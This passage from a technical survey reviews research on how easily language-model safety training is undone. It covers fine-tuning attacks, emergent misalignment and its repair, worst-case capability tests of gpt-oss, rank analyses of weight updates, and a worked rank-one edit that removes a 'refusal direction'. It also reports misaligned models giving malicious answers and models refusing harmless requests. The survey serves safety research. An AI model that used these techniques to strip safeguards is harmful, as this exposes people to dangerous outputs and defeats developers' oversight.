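To test this, Huang and colleagues wrote four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to a wide variety of styles. The narrower the set, the faster the model's safety declined afterwards, even when the second fine-tune used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. They couldn't measure the forces in models of this size, so they describe the experiments as consistent with the theory, not as a direct test of it. The result suggests that safety training is easy to reverse partly because of how little variety developers put in the safe answers. The stock refusals that Qi and colleagues found in Llama 2 and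 Gemma are close to the narrowest case. Varied data slowed the decline, but Huang and colleagues don't claim that it would prevent it.

Which examples a later fine-tune uses may matter too. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea of elasticity to single training examples and argues that those that differ most from the aligned model's predictions exert the strongest pull.

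If models return to what they learned in pretraining, a developer might change the pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the text. In test scenarios, the base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time without these documents and 9% with them. After identical post-training, and with a prompt that asked for good behaviour, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

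Another of their models is harder to explain by elasticity. It was trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, but after post-training it chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained without extra documents of either kind. A simple pull back towards pretraining would have made it choose that option more often. These tests also measured which of two options a model chose, so they don't show how well the effect would persist after an attacker's fine-tuning.

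This work makes a fairly good case that ordinary fine-tuning is easy to undo with more fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that every safeguard has to be easy to undo. A model's tendency to revert depends on how varied the safety data is and on what the model learned earlier, and developers control both.

### When the behaviour to be reversed is bad

Everyone should hope that the last round of training is easy to reverse when a developer finds that a model has learned a harmful behavior, or when a company downloads a model that a stranger has tampered with. People who want safeguards to be permanent tend to imagine the opposite case, in which a malicious person tries to undo a good intervention.

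The best-known example is emergent misalignment. After researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this with 6,000 examples of flawed code, then repaired the model with only 35 training steps on about 120 examples of secure code. The misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead brought the score down to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

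If an easily reversed intervention counts as a failure, then the training on flawed code failed. This is a fair use of the standard, though it sounds odd, because an attacker who wanted to spread a permanently malicious version of the model would not have achieved that goal.

After 180 steps of repair, a wider set of tests showed that some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level. The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated data mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects, while data of the original kind does more to undo the training itself. They warn that their result applies to this type of misalignment, not to misaligned behaviour in general.

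Researchers can get a similar effect without any training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models along single directions in their activations, associated with traits such as sarcasm and deception. Steering brought misaligned models almost back to normal, and it also made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases.

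A repair this easy may also be easy to undo. Huang and colleagues took misaligned models, realigned them with harmless data and then exposed them to the bad data again. The misalignment came back faster than it had first appeared, especially in models that had trained on the bad data for longer. The repaired models they chose had scored about the same as before any of the training, so a model can look fully repaired and still be easier to corrupt than one that was never misaligned.

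### Is repair as cheap as damage?

Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), compared misaligning models with repairing them more systematically. They imagined a company that wants to make an untrusted model safe before using it. They took four safety-trained models with seven to nine billion weights, misaligned each one with six different fine-tuning methods, and then tried to repair two of the models with the same six methods. They measured the share of 1,900 unsafe questions that received an unsafe answer.

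With LoRA, 13 examples were enough to seriously damage three of the four models. The fourth, Gemma 2, withstood every method except ORPO, which trains a model both to imitate preferred answers and to rank them above rejected ones. ORPO was also the most effective method of misalignment overall. DPO, which trains only the ranking, was usually the best method for repair. When Zhang and colleagues used DPO to repair a copy of Llama 3.1 that they had misaligned with ORPO, the share of unsafe answers fell by 76 percentage points, but the model's average score on four general tests also fell, by about 9 points out of 100.

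DPO did not repair every model. It made the copy of Llama 3.1 that had been misaligned with LoRA no safer, and it lowered that copy's general ability by nearly 12 points. Other methods reduced the copy's rate of unsafe answers by up to 32 percentage points. Someone who downloads a damaged model might not know how it was damaged, and so might not know which repair to try.

Realignment could even make a model less safe. Attacks that didn't use ORPO had largely failed on Gemma 2, so the attacked copies needed little repair. When Zhang and colleagues realigned those copies with ORPO anyway, the share of unsafe answers rose by 19 to 40 points.

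Zhang and colleagues also put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of damage and repair. With each round, the damage left the model a little less unsafe and the repair left it a little less safe, and its general ability declined modestly. This looks like the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found, but both results could well hold, because a model can change faster and still change less overall. Huang and colleagues measured how quickly a model changed when it was given the same data again, while Zhang and colleagues measured how far it had changed by the end of each round.

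The usual reply to the argument from usefulness is that developers can try to make one harmful change hard and leave the rest easy. The trainability condition in Rosati and colleagues' work on immunization requires this. A developer who regrets a change can also restore an earlier copy of the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but a company that has only the damaged copy can't.

Zhang and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 give some reason to think that selectivity is possible, and that a model need not be equally easy to change in both directions. LoRA failed to misalign this model, but after ORPO had misaligned it, LoRA reduced the share of unsafe answers by 36 percentage points. So with LoRA, at least, the model was easier to repair than to damage. This is far from proof, because it is only one model and the repair used different data from the attack.

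### What the model can do once its safeguards are gone

One can also judge a model by assuming that an attacker will remove its safeguards and asking what the attacker gains. That judgment hardly depends on how easily the safeguards come off.

OpenAI reversed gpt-oss's safety training itself before releasing the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker with technical expertise and a budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Further training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% and left the model's general abilities intact. The researchers then trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking.

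OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions that mattered for the decision. One was whether the altered model would reach OpenAI's High level, which in biology means giving a novice real help in creating a known biological threat. The other was whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

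OpenAI's standard and one based on how well a safeguard survives fine-tuning lead to different conclusions on one of these tests, which asks long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat human experts, who scored about 20%. By the fine-tuning standard, the safeguard clearly failed. But the altered model's score was statistically indistinguishable from those of three open-weight models that people could already download, so by OpenAI's standard the release had added very little.

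On the hacking tests, the original model never refused, and the extra training brought little improvement. Every version failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints.

The comparison resembles the one in Henderson and colleagues' definitions, except that OpenAI in effect subtracts what an attacker could do with the best alternative already available, rather than with random weights. This standard is much easier to meet, and it gets easier as other developers release stronger models. It also depends on those developers' safeguards being weak. Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past the other models' refusals, so their baseline was what those models could do without refusing. If everyone else's safeguards were hard to remove, the available alternatives would be less dangerous, and the same release would add more to what an attacker could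 do.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give the other open-weight models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. They also note that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work and that some results were noisy. Finally, they warn against judging a release only by the risk it adds. If each new open model scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, no single release looks important, but after ten releases the best open model scores 20 points higher, and this standard would not have counted any of those releases as a mistake.

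The cost of inverting a model's safety training doesn't show how capable the resulting model is, so measuring capability adds useful information. The research organisation FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes tests in which researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models of different sizes. The larger models had more dangerous capabilities, so an attacker who spent the same $200 on a larger model would gain more of those capabilities.

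But the standard supports releasing a model only while the best open models remain below the dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They expected developers would then need new ways to release models safely, and their first example was a method that stops users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

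## Is the weight change made by safety training low-rank?

If safety training changes a model along only a few directions, a small fine-tune might undo it by cancelling the change along those directions. Researchers test whether the change is this limited by examining the weight difference, ΔW. The plain rank of a real ΔW is nearly always at or near the maximum, so they use softer measures such as the stable rank. These measures can give very different values for the same matrix, and much of the disagreement over whether fine-tuning updates are low-rank or nearly full-rank comes from the choice of measure.

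### Five ways to count directions

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares five measures, all computed from the singular values of ΔW. The energy of a direction is its singular value squared, and pᵢ is the share of the total energy in the i-th strongest direction.

- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest.
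- The 90% energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy.
- The entropy effective rank is exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of them all. If k directions are equally strong and the rest are zero, it equals k.
- The participation ratio is 1 / Σ pᵢ². It also equals k in that case.
- The stable rank, in this notation, is 1 / p₁.

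A matrix with 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 1, has a total energy (the sum of its squared singular values) of 10² + 99 × 1² = 199.

- Every singular value is above 0.1, so the threshold count is 100.
- The strongest direction supplies 100 of the 179.1 units that make up 90% of the energy. It takes 80 more directions to supply the rest, so the energy rank is 81.
- The entropy effective rank is about 88.
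- The participation ratio is 199² / (100² + 99), or about 3.9.
- The stable rank is 199 / 100, or about 2.

The same matrix has a rank of 100 or 2, depending on the measure. It has one strong direction and a long tail of weak ones, and the tail holds about half the energy. The threshold count reflects the length of the tail, while the stable rank mostly reflects the strength of the first direction.

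Three of the five measures come from one formula, with a setting α that controls how much the strongest directions count:

R(α) = (p₁^α + p₂^α + …)^(1/(1 − α))

At α = 0, R(α) counts every direction with nonzero energy, so it is the threshold count with the threshold set to zero. At α = 2 it is the participation ratio, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the stable rank. For any matrix, R(α) never increases with α, so a high threshold count alongside a low stable rank is not evidence about training.

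A useful baseline is a matrix with no structure. If every entry of an m × n matrix is independent random noise, its stable rank is close to mn / (√m + √n)², which is 25 for a 100 × 100 matrix. The example's stable rank of 2 is far below that, but its threshold count is about the same as that of noise.

### Early evidence of a small footprint

Two studies from 2024, on models that are now old, suggested that safety depends on a small part of a model. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language in which each request combined an operation with an object. Only the combination could make a request unsafe, as when the operation is "design" and the object is a bomb. They then trained the models to answer unsafe requests with a single blank token, and examined the weight change ΔW in the last layers.

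The strongest 15 directions of ΔW responded to unsafe requests and hardly at all to safe ones. Safe requests were roughly like the pair (2, −1), which the toy two-by-two matrix turned into zero. Successful jailbreaks also produced little response, which helps explain why they worked. When Jain and colleagues made ΔW larger than training had made it, models trained with the weakest of their three methods became more resistant to jailbreaks without performing worse on safe requests. They found a similar separation between safe and unsafe requests in Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their results show which inputs the strongest directions affect, but not how much of the weight change lies in those directions.

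Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight in Llama 2's chat models for its importance to refusing harmful requests and to giving harmless answers. Removing the weights that mattered only for refusals, less than 3% of the total, raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. When they removed directions instead of single weights, removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 in each matrix, or about 2.5%, was enough to undo most refusals.

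They had to separate the directions that matter for refusals from those that ordinary tasks need. When they removed just the most important direction for refusals, without checking whether ordinary tasks also needed it, the 7B model's accuracy fell to 38%.

Wei and colleagues found that refusal depends on a small part of the finished model, but they never compared its weights with the weights before safety training. Safety training could have changed many other parts as well, so the 2.5% doesn't measure the rank of the safety update.

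### Keeping three to six directions

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested ΔW itself in *LoX*. They aligned the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 base model on between 22,500 and 65,600 human judgements about which of two answers was better. They then rebuilt the aligned model by adding only the strongest few directions of each matrix's ΔW to the base weights, and sent the rebuilt model 100 harmful requests.

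For the model with the most alignment data, six directions per matrix were enough to bring refusals to within one percentage point of the full model's rate. The Llama model with the least data needed only three, as did two aligned versions of Mistral, a model of about the same size. Llama's matrices have at least 4,096 directions each, so six is at most about 0.15% of them. This is strong evidence that a low-rank part of ΔW is enough for refusing direct requests. Perin and colleagues did not test removing the top six directions and keeping the rest, so the rest might be enough too.

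The same paper's measurements also show that ΔW as a whole was not low-rank. Its ten strongest directions held only about 15% to 22% of its energy (39% to 47% of its size, measured as the square root of energy). The top 100 directions held roughly 37% to 45% of the energy, the top 500 held 65% to 69%, and the top 2,000 held about 93%, so the 90% energy rank was between 500 and 2,000. ΔW was still far from random noise, because the ten strongest directions of a random matrix of that size would hold only about 1% of the energy.

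A low-rank part of the update can therefore be enough to produce the behaviour even when the update as a whole is not low-rank. Suppose, in the example with 100 singular values, that refusal depended only on the strongest direction. Deleting the other 99 directions would remove half the energy of the weight change, yet the model would refuse exactly as before. Neither claim follows from the finding that a few directions in a model's activations carry refusal, because both claims are about the change in the weights.

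### What the other directions do

Even if a few directions are enough for refusal, work on other behaviours suggests that the rest have some use and are not just by-products of training.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, split weight updates into a "head" of the 16 strongest directions and a "tail" of everything else. They trained two versions of a model on preferences between answers, one with data that favoured quick, shallow tasks and the other with data that favoured tasks with several steps. Adding only the head to the original model produced most of the visible change in behaviour, while adding only the tail changed its behaviour little. A model that combined the head from one version with the tail from the other behaved like the version that supplied the head.

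They then tried restricting the training itself to the head, by deleting the tail after every step. The resulting models performed much worse than the fully trained ones, especially on unfamiliar tasks. So the strongest directions could reproduce the trained behaviour, but training seems to have needed the other directions to learn it. This result may not carry over to safety training, because the models were trained on tasks with answers that a program could check, not on refusing harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues also trained with LoRA at rank 64, so their updates could never use more than 64 directions per matrix.

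Some evidence about safety comes from models trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. Earlier work had found that the single strongest direction of the weight change carries nearly all of the improvement in reasoning. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) kept only that direction in five models and measured the effect on other abilities. On the SafetyBench test, four of the models lost about four points out of 100. The fifth, which had also been through supervised fine-tuning, gained 21 points.

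Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions help preserve safety and general knowledge. But when they deleted those directions, they also enlarged the remaining one to the size of the whole original update. They say it would otherwise have been too weak to have an effect. The enlargement alone might have caused the loss of safety and knowledge, so the experiment can't show that the deleted directions preserved either.

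### The same shape without any alignment

Fine-tuning on any data might change the weights strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. If so, that pattern can't explain why safety training in particular is easy to undo. Altaf tested this by fine-tuning the same small models on different data.

An update from instruction training had a stable rank 4.5 times lower than that of noise, taken as the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. Their threshold counts were much closer, at 97% of the maximum for the update and 99.6% for noise, which at first gave Altaf the impression that fine-tuning barely differs from noise.

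The next runs used other text in place of the instructions, with the same model, training settings and number of tokens. One used Wikipedia articles, another used Python code, and a third used the Wikipedia articles with the words of each document shuffled. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, as percentages of the highest possible rank. It also includes two runs with DPO, the preference-ranking method.

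| | Threshold count | Entropy effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 43.6 |
| Pretrained weights themselves | 97.6 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 53.7 | 17.8 |
| Update: instructions | 97.3 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 38.1 | 9.7 |
| Update: Wikipedia | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 36.5 | 9.3 |
| Update: Python code | 97.5 | 81.7 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 9.4 |
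| Update: shuffled words | 94.1 | 74.5 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Update: DPO | 96.6 | 81.0 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 5.3 |
| Update: DPO, half the labels swapped | 96.7 | 81.1 | 53.7 | 30.4 | 5.5 |

All the updates had a few strong directions and a long tail. In the instruction update, the strongest direction held 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise, but most of the energy was in the tail. Fine-tuning updates can therefore be called high-rank, because they use many directions, and also concentrated, because the strongest directions hold more energy than they would in noise.

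On this model, the instruction, Wikipedia and code updates were almost indistinguishable. On a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the type of training data made a small but repeatable difference. The stable rank was 3.4% for code, 2.5% for instructions and 2.0% for Wikipedia, and a second run with a different random seed and sample of data changed each figure by no more than 0.03 percentage points. Instruction training fell between the other two, so it didn't stand out on this model either.

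Altaf matched the number of tokens across runs, but code files are long, so the code runs took fewer training steps. In an extra run, Altaf trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, which took more than twice as much code. This made the code update less concentrated and moved it further from the instruction update. The shape of the update therefore depends on the amount of training as well as the data.

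The shuffled text gave the most concentrated updates, with a single direction holding 9% of the energy in Qwen and 21% in SmolLM2. Altaf could not explain this concentration. A push towards common words would not set these updates apart, because the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates had that effect too. The result still shows that a very low stable rank can come from text that a model can learn almost nothing from.

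### Preferences with half the labels swapped

The two DPO runs test preference training more directly. Altaf started from the instruction-trained Qwen model and used 10,000 pairs of answers in which one answer was marked as better. The control run used the same pairs but swapped the labels in a random half of them, leaving no overall preference to learn. On about 190 new pairs, the model trained on the correct labels favoured the better answer 65% of the time, while the control was at chance, with 51%. But the two updates were the same size, and their stable ranks were 5.3% and 5.5%, so almost none of the concentration came from learning the preferences.

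The learning did seem to affect the direction of the updates. Altaf compared whole updates by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine was 0.084 between two proper DPO runs with different seeds. It was 0.040 between the first of these runs and the control, even though both used exactly the same training pairs, and 0.001 between the second run and the control. Altaf is cautious about this result because there was only one control run and the two proper runs shared 16% of their training pairs.

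None of the experiment's training data was meant specifically to teach refusal, so the finding that alignment gives the weight change no special shape applies only to instruction following and general preferences. Nobody has reported the same comparison with a set of refusals. The alignment data that Perin and colleagues used did include judgements about harmful answers, and their update also had a few strong directions and a long tail, but they had no matched run on unrelated text to compare it with.

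### Released models and the rounding floor

Altaf also measured thirteen pairs of released models with up to eight billion weights, subtracting the earlier version's weights from the later one's. Seven pairs compared a base model with its instruction-following version, three compared successive training stages of OLMo 2, and three compared a base model with a specialist in maths or code. All thirteen showed the same pattern, with threshold counts between 91% and 99% and stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of noise. The weight changes in the instruction-following models were not consistently more or less concentrated than those in the specialists.

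Some of these figures are less reliable than they look, because developers usually publish weights rounded to about eight binary digits. Subtracting one rounded set from another leaves a small random error in every entry of ΔW, which adds weak directions to it. Altaf simulated the rounding to find the strongest direction it could create, and called that direction's singular value the rounding floor.

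For most pairs, more than 90% of the directions were above the floor. The share was only 13% for the preference-training stage of OLMo 2 and 3% for the reinforcement-learning stage that followed. These stages changed the weights by less than half a percent of their size, and 39% and 52% of the entries in ΔW, respectively, were exactly zero because the published values were identical before and after each stage. Their high threshold counts may be largely due to rounding, and Altaf draws no conclusion from them about preference training. Altaf's own first attempts at fine-tuning had a related fault, in that they stored the weights at the same low precision during training, and between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed.

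Measuring the rank of a weight change does not reveal whether the wrong base model was subtracted. The main published base model of OLMo 2 turned out not to be the parent of the instruction-trained model, and the cosine similarity between their weights was 0.00. The difference between these unrelated models had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, close to the 8.0% found with what seems to be the true parent, a checkpoint from a later phase of pretraining.

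Rank also doesn't show whether a change is useful or destructive. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that the entropy effective rank of a model's whole weight matrices, as opposed to ΔW, hardly changes in post-training, and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf repeated the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B and found a change of 0.13%. Adding a random update of the same size as the real one changed the rank by only 0.5% but cut the model's score on school maths problems from 59.5% to about 5%. The damage was about as bad when the random update also had exactly the same singular values as the real one, and therefore the same rank by every measure, and differed only in its directions.

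### Strengthening, filtering or freezing the important directions

If a few directions are enough for refusal, a developer could try to protect them by making them stronger. Perin and colleagues did this with their method, LoX, which needs no training. It adds a further 1.25 times the top few directions of ΔW to the aligned model, making those directions 2.25 times as strong. The researchers then fine-tuned the models with and without this change and measured the share of 100 harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer.

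| Model and number of alignment examples | After maths training | After general instructions | After ten examples of total obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 22,500 | 47% → 13% | 69% → 56% | 69% → 81% |
| Llama 2, 65,600 | 11% → 0% | 32% → 9% | 84% → 42% |
| Mistral, 22,500 | 12% → 10% | 80% → 77% | 48% → 16% |
| Mistral, 65,600 | 22% → 10% | 69% → 66% | 37% → 3% |

In each cell, the first figure is without LoX and the second is with it. For the last Mistral model, LoX added only half of the top directions' strength, because adding more produced nonsense. LoX helped in eleven of the twelve cases, though sometimes by very little. In another test, 100 openly harmful examples raised the better-aligned Llama model's rate of harmful answers to 63% without LoX and 9% with it.

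The obedience results are averages of three runs that varied widely. For the better-aligned Llama model with LoX, the runs gave 12%, 38% and 77%. LoX also stopped helping on the maths data when the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was doubled. The test with harmful examples lasted only 100 steps, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who trains for longer.

Even without an attack, the method lowered the better-aligned Llama model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5. Strengthening all of ΔW by the same factor lowered the score to 1.53 and produced many nonsensical answers. This is a practical reason to strengthen only a few directions, whether or not safety is stored in them.

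Perin and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the top directions of ΔW, the weight change made by safety training. They call these directions the safety subspace. To support this, they measured how much of the model's total change from the base model lay in the ten strongest directions. For the better-aligned Llama model, this share fell from 39% to 22% after maths training.

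But that share would also fall if the maths training left those directions alone and changed the weights elsewhere, because the total change would grow while the safety part stayed the same. A change at right angles to the alignment update and about one and a half times its size would produce the whole drop. This is quite possible, because the maths training used a learning rate ten times higher. The measurement is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning disrupts the safety directions in particular.

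Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea more directly on five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned aligned models on maths problems or harmful answers, and measured what share of each new update lay along the top directions of the alignment update. That share was no larger for the harmful updates than for the maths updates, and in both cases it was no larger than the share along randomly chosen directions.

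The top directions had a somewhat larger effect on behaviour. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of a new update that lay along these directions, maths updates tended to improve maths skill more, and harmful updates tended to do more harm, than when they kept the same number of random directions. The differences were often small. On one Llama model, the harmfulness score was 3.66 out of 5 when they kept the top three quarters of the directions and about 3.55 when they kept a random three quarters. They see the top directions as ones in which any change to the weights has a large effect, whether helpful or harmful. This fits well with Altaf's finding that updates have much the same shape whatever the data.

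It also makes filtering look unpromising. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did skill at maths. They repeated the tests with updates from training on safe answers alone and found no cleaner separation. Researchers still propose defences based on a low-rank safety subspace. *LSSF* (2026), for example, extracts what it treats as the main safety components of an update to Llama 3.1 and uses the entropy of the singular values to set how much to keep.

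LoX can still work, but its success needn't depend on safety having a special place in the weights. Perin and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation. They measured how often the model gave harmful answers as they moved its weights in different directions, and found that the ordinary aligned model was close to the edge of the safe region. LoX had moved it further inside, so the same fine-tune no longer pushed it out of the region.

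A developer might also try freezing the weights that matter most for safety. Wei and colleagues did this while fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model on harmless instructions, which normally erodes its safety. With ten training examples, freezing the 67% of weights most important for safety cut the share of harmful requests the model answered from 53% to 23%. With fifty examples, freezing 48% of the weights made no difference, and freezing 67% only cut the share from 91% to 85%. They suggest that the fine-tuning created new routes around the old safety mechanism. If so, an attacker doesn't have to reverse the safety update along the directions it used, and a safeguard spread over thousands of directions could be as easy to get around as one that uses six.

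## Refusal and steering: behaviour carried by a few directions

Safety training can change a model's weights in thousands of directions and still leave refusal dependent on very few directions in its activations. An attacker can then disable refusal without any training by finding one of those directions and blocking it. Spreading refusal over more directions could make this attack harder, but it might do nothing against fine-tuning.

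### Removing a direction is a rank-one edit

Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. For any activation x, the number rᵀx measures how far x extends along r. Subtracting that much of r gives

x′ = x − r rᵀx

Nothing of r remains in x′, because rᵀx′ = rᵀx − (rᵀr)(rᵀx) = 0. This is a form of steering.

A permanent change to the weights can do the same job. A matrix W with input a adds Wa to the model's activations. Without its component along r, that contribution is Wa − r rᵀWa, or (W − r rᵀW)a. The edited matrix is therefore W − r rᵀW, and the weight difference is

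ΔW = −r rᵀW

This is a column, −r, multiplied by a row, rᵀW, so its rank is 1 however large W is. Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and W is the two-by-two matrix below. Then rᵀW is (2.6, 4.8).

```
W             ΔW                 W + ΔW
3   4         −1.56  −2.88        1.44   1.12
1   3         −2.08  −3.84       −1.08  −0.84
```

Both columns of ΔW are multiples of r, and both columns of the edited matrix are orthogonal to r. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed that making this edit in every matrix that adds to the activations has exactly the same effect as removing r at every step while the model runs.

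A rank-1 LoRA on the same matrices could store the edit exactly, with −r as B and rᵀW as A. Lermen and colleagues hoped for safeguards guaranteed to withstand LoRA up to a certain rank. If a model's refusals depend on one direction, no such guarantee can hold, even at rank 1.

The edit deletes everything that W writes along r, including anything learned in pretraining, and leaves the rest of the safety update in place, so it is not the inverse of that update.

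### Thirteen models in 2024

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models, all now old, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each model they found a direction whose removal sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

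Fine-tuning attacks at the time required examples of harmful answers and a training run. Removing a direction required only harmful and harmless requests and the ability to record and change the model's activations. A dollar figure would not capture this reduction in what an attacker needs to invert safety training.

The edit removed refusal less completely than the paper's title suggests. The edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78–84% of a further set of 159 harmful requests. The edited Llama 2 models did so for 61–80% without Meta's standing instructions, but for only 4–23% with them. The Llama models could apparently still refuse in some way that didn't depend on r. This gave little protection in practice, because anyone with the weights can also choose the instructions.

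### Cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They required that adding more of a direction should steadily increase refusals, and that removing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

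Many directions met both requirements. They formed what the researchers call a concept cone, which is every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. With two b's, the cone contains b₁, b₂ and every direction between them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In the larger cones, more of the directions worked poorly. Larger Qwen models supported cones of more dimensions than smaller ones did.

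Extra refusal directions protect a model if they are redundant, meaning that each can produce a refusal without the others and an attacker has to remove them all. If the model instead needs all of its directions in order to refuse, removing any one of them is enough to disable refusal, and extra directions only give an attacker more to choose from. Removing any direction in a good cone disables refusal, so the size of the cone does not measure redundancy.

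Wollschläger and colleagues also found that directions at right angles can still depend on each other. When they removed one direction, another at right angles to it became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They then searched for directions that could each be removed without disturbing the others, and found several in each model. Each had less effect by itself. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, removing four or more of them together defeated refusal more often than removing the usual average direction. So refusal in that model seems to have some redundancy, but an attacker can remove several directions almost as easily as one.

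Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the directions for 11 categories of refusal typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones.

The number of directions an attacker must remove depends on the model. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, compared the activations of three chat models with those of their base models and removed the strongest directions of the difference. Removing three of them cut refusals from 99% to 0% in Gemma 2 9B, from 96% to 54% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 97% to 80% in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing three random directions had little effect. Making refusals collapse required removing one direction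 in Gemma, about ten in Qwen and a block of twenty in Llama.

The strongest directions didn't always matter most. In Llama, removing only the second strongest had almost no effect on refusal. Nakamura also found that differences unrelated to safety, such as the one between English and French text, occupied similarly few directions. Low rank in the activations is therefore not specific to safety, and Altaf found the same for low stable rank in the weights.

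### Why refusals that start alike share a direction

A model trained to refuse requests about fraud, weapons and harassment uses much the same direction to handle them all. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this to the stock phrases that refusals begin with.

To predict the next token, a model compares its final activation, h, with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Call these vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model currently gives the tokens. If a training example has a refusal that starts with token t, the gradient of the training error with respect to h is

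g = −uₜ + (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …)

Training moves h the opposite way, towards uₜ and away from a weighted average of the tokens the model expected. When every refusal in the training data starts with "I", uₜ is the same vector in every example. A request about fraud and one about weapons then push the activations in nearly the same direction, as long as the average in brackets is similar for both.

Labunets makes "starting alike" precise with a large table. It has a row for each training refusal and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the token that opens the refusal and 0 everywhere else. Because no row contains two 1s, the columns are at right angles, and the squared singular values are simply the number of refusals that start with each token. They add up to N, the number of refusals. The stable rank of the table is therefore

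N ÷ (uses of the most common opening) = 1 ÷ (share of refusals that have that opening)

If all the refusals start the same way, the stable rank is 1. With 80 refusals and sixteen openings used five times each, it is 80 ÷ 5 = 16. If half of the 80 start with "I" and the other half are spread over fifteen other openings, it is 80 ÷ 40 = 2. A developer who adds many new phrasings to the training data will gain little if one stock phrase still dominates.

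The lemma describes the training targets, but its effect on the model can weaken because the vectors for different tokens overlap, the model's own predictions enter the gradient, and the gradient passes back through the layers. Labunets proves that if a layer transformed every example's gradient by the same matrix, the stable rank could change by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. Real layers transform each example differently, and κ may be so large that the limit is useless, so the experiments matter more than this theorem.

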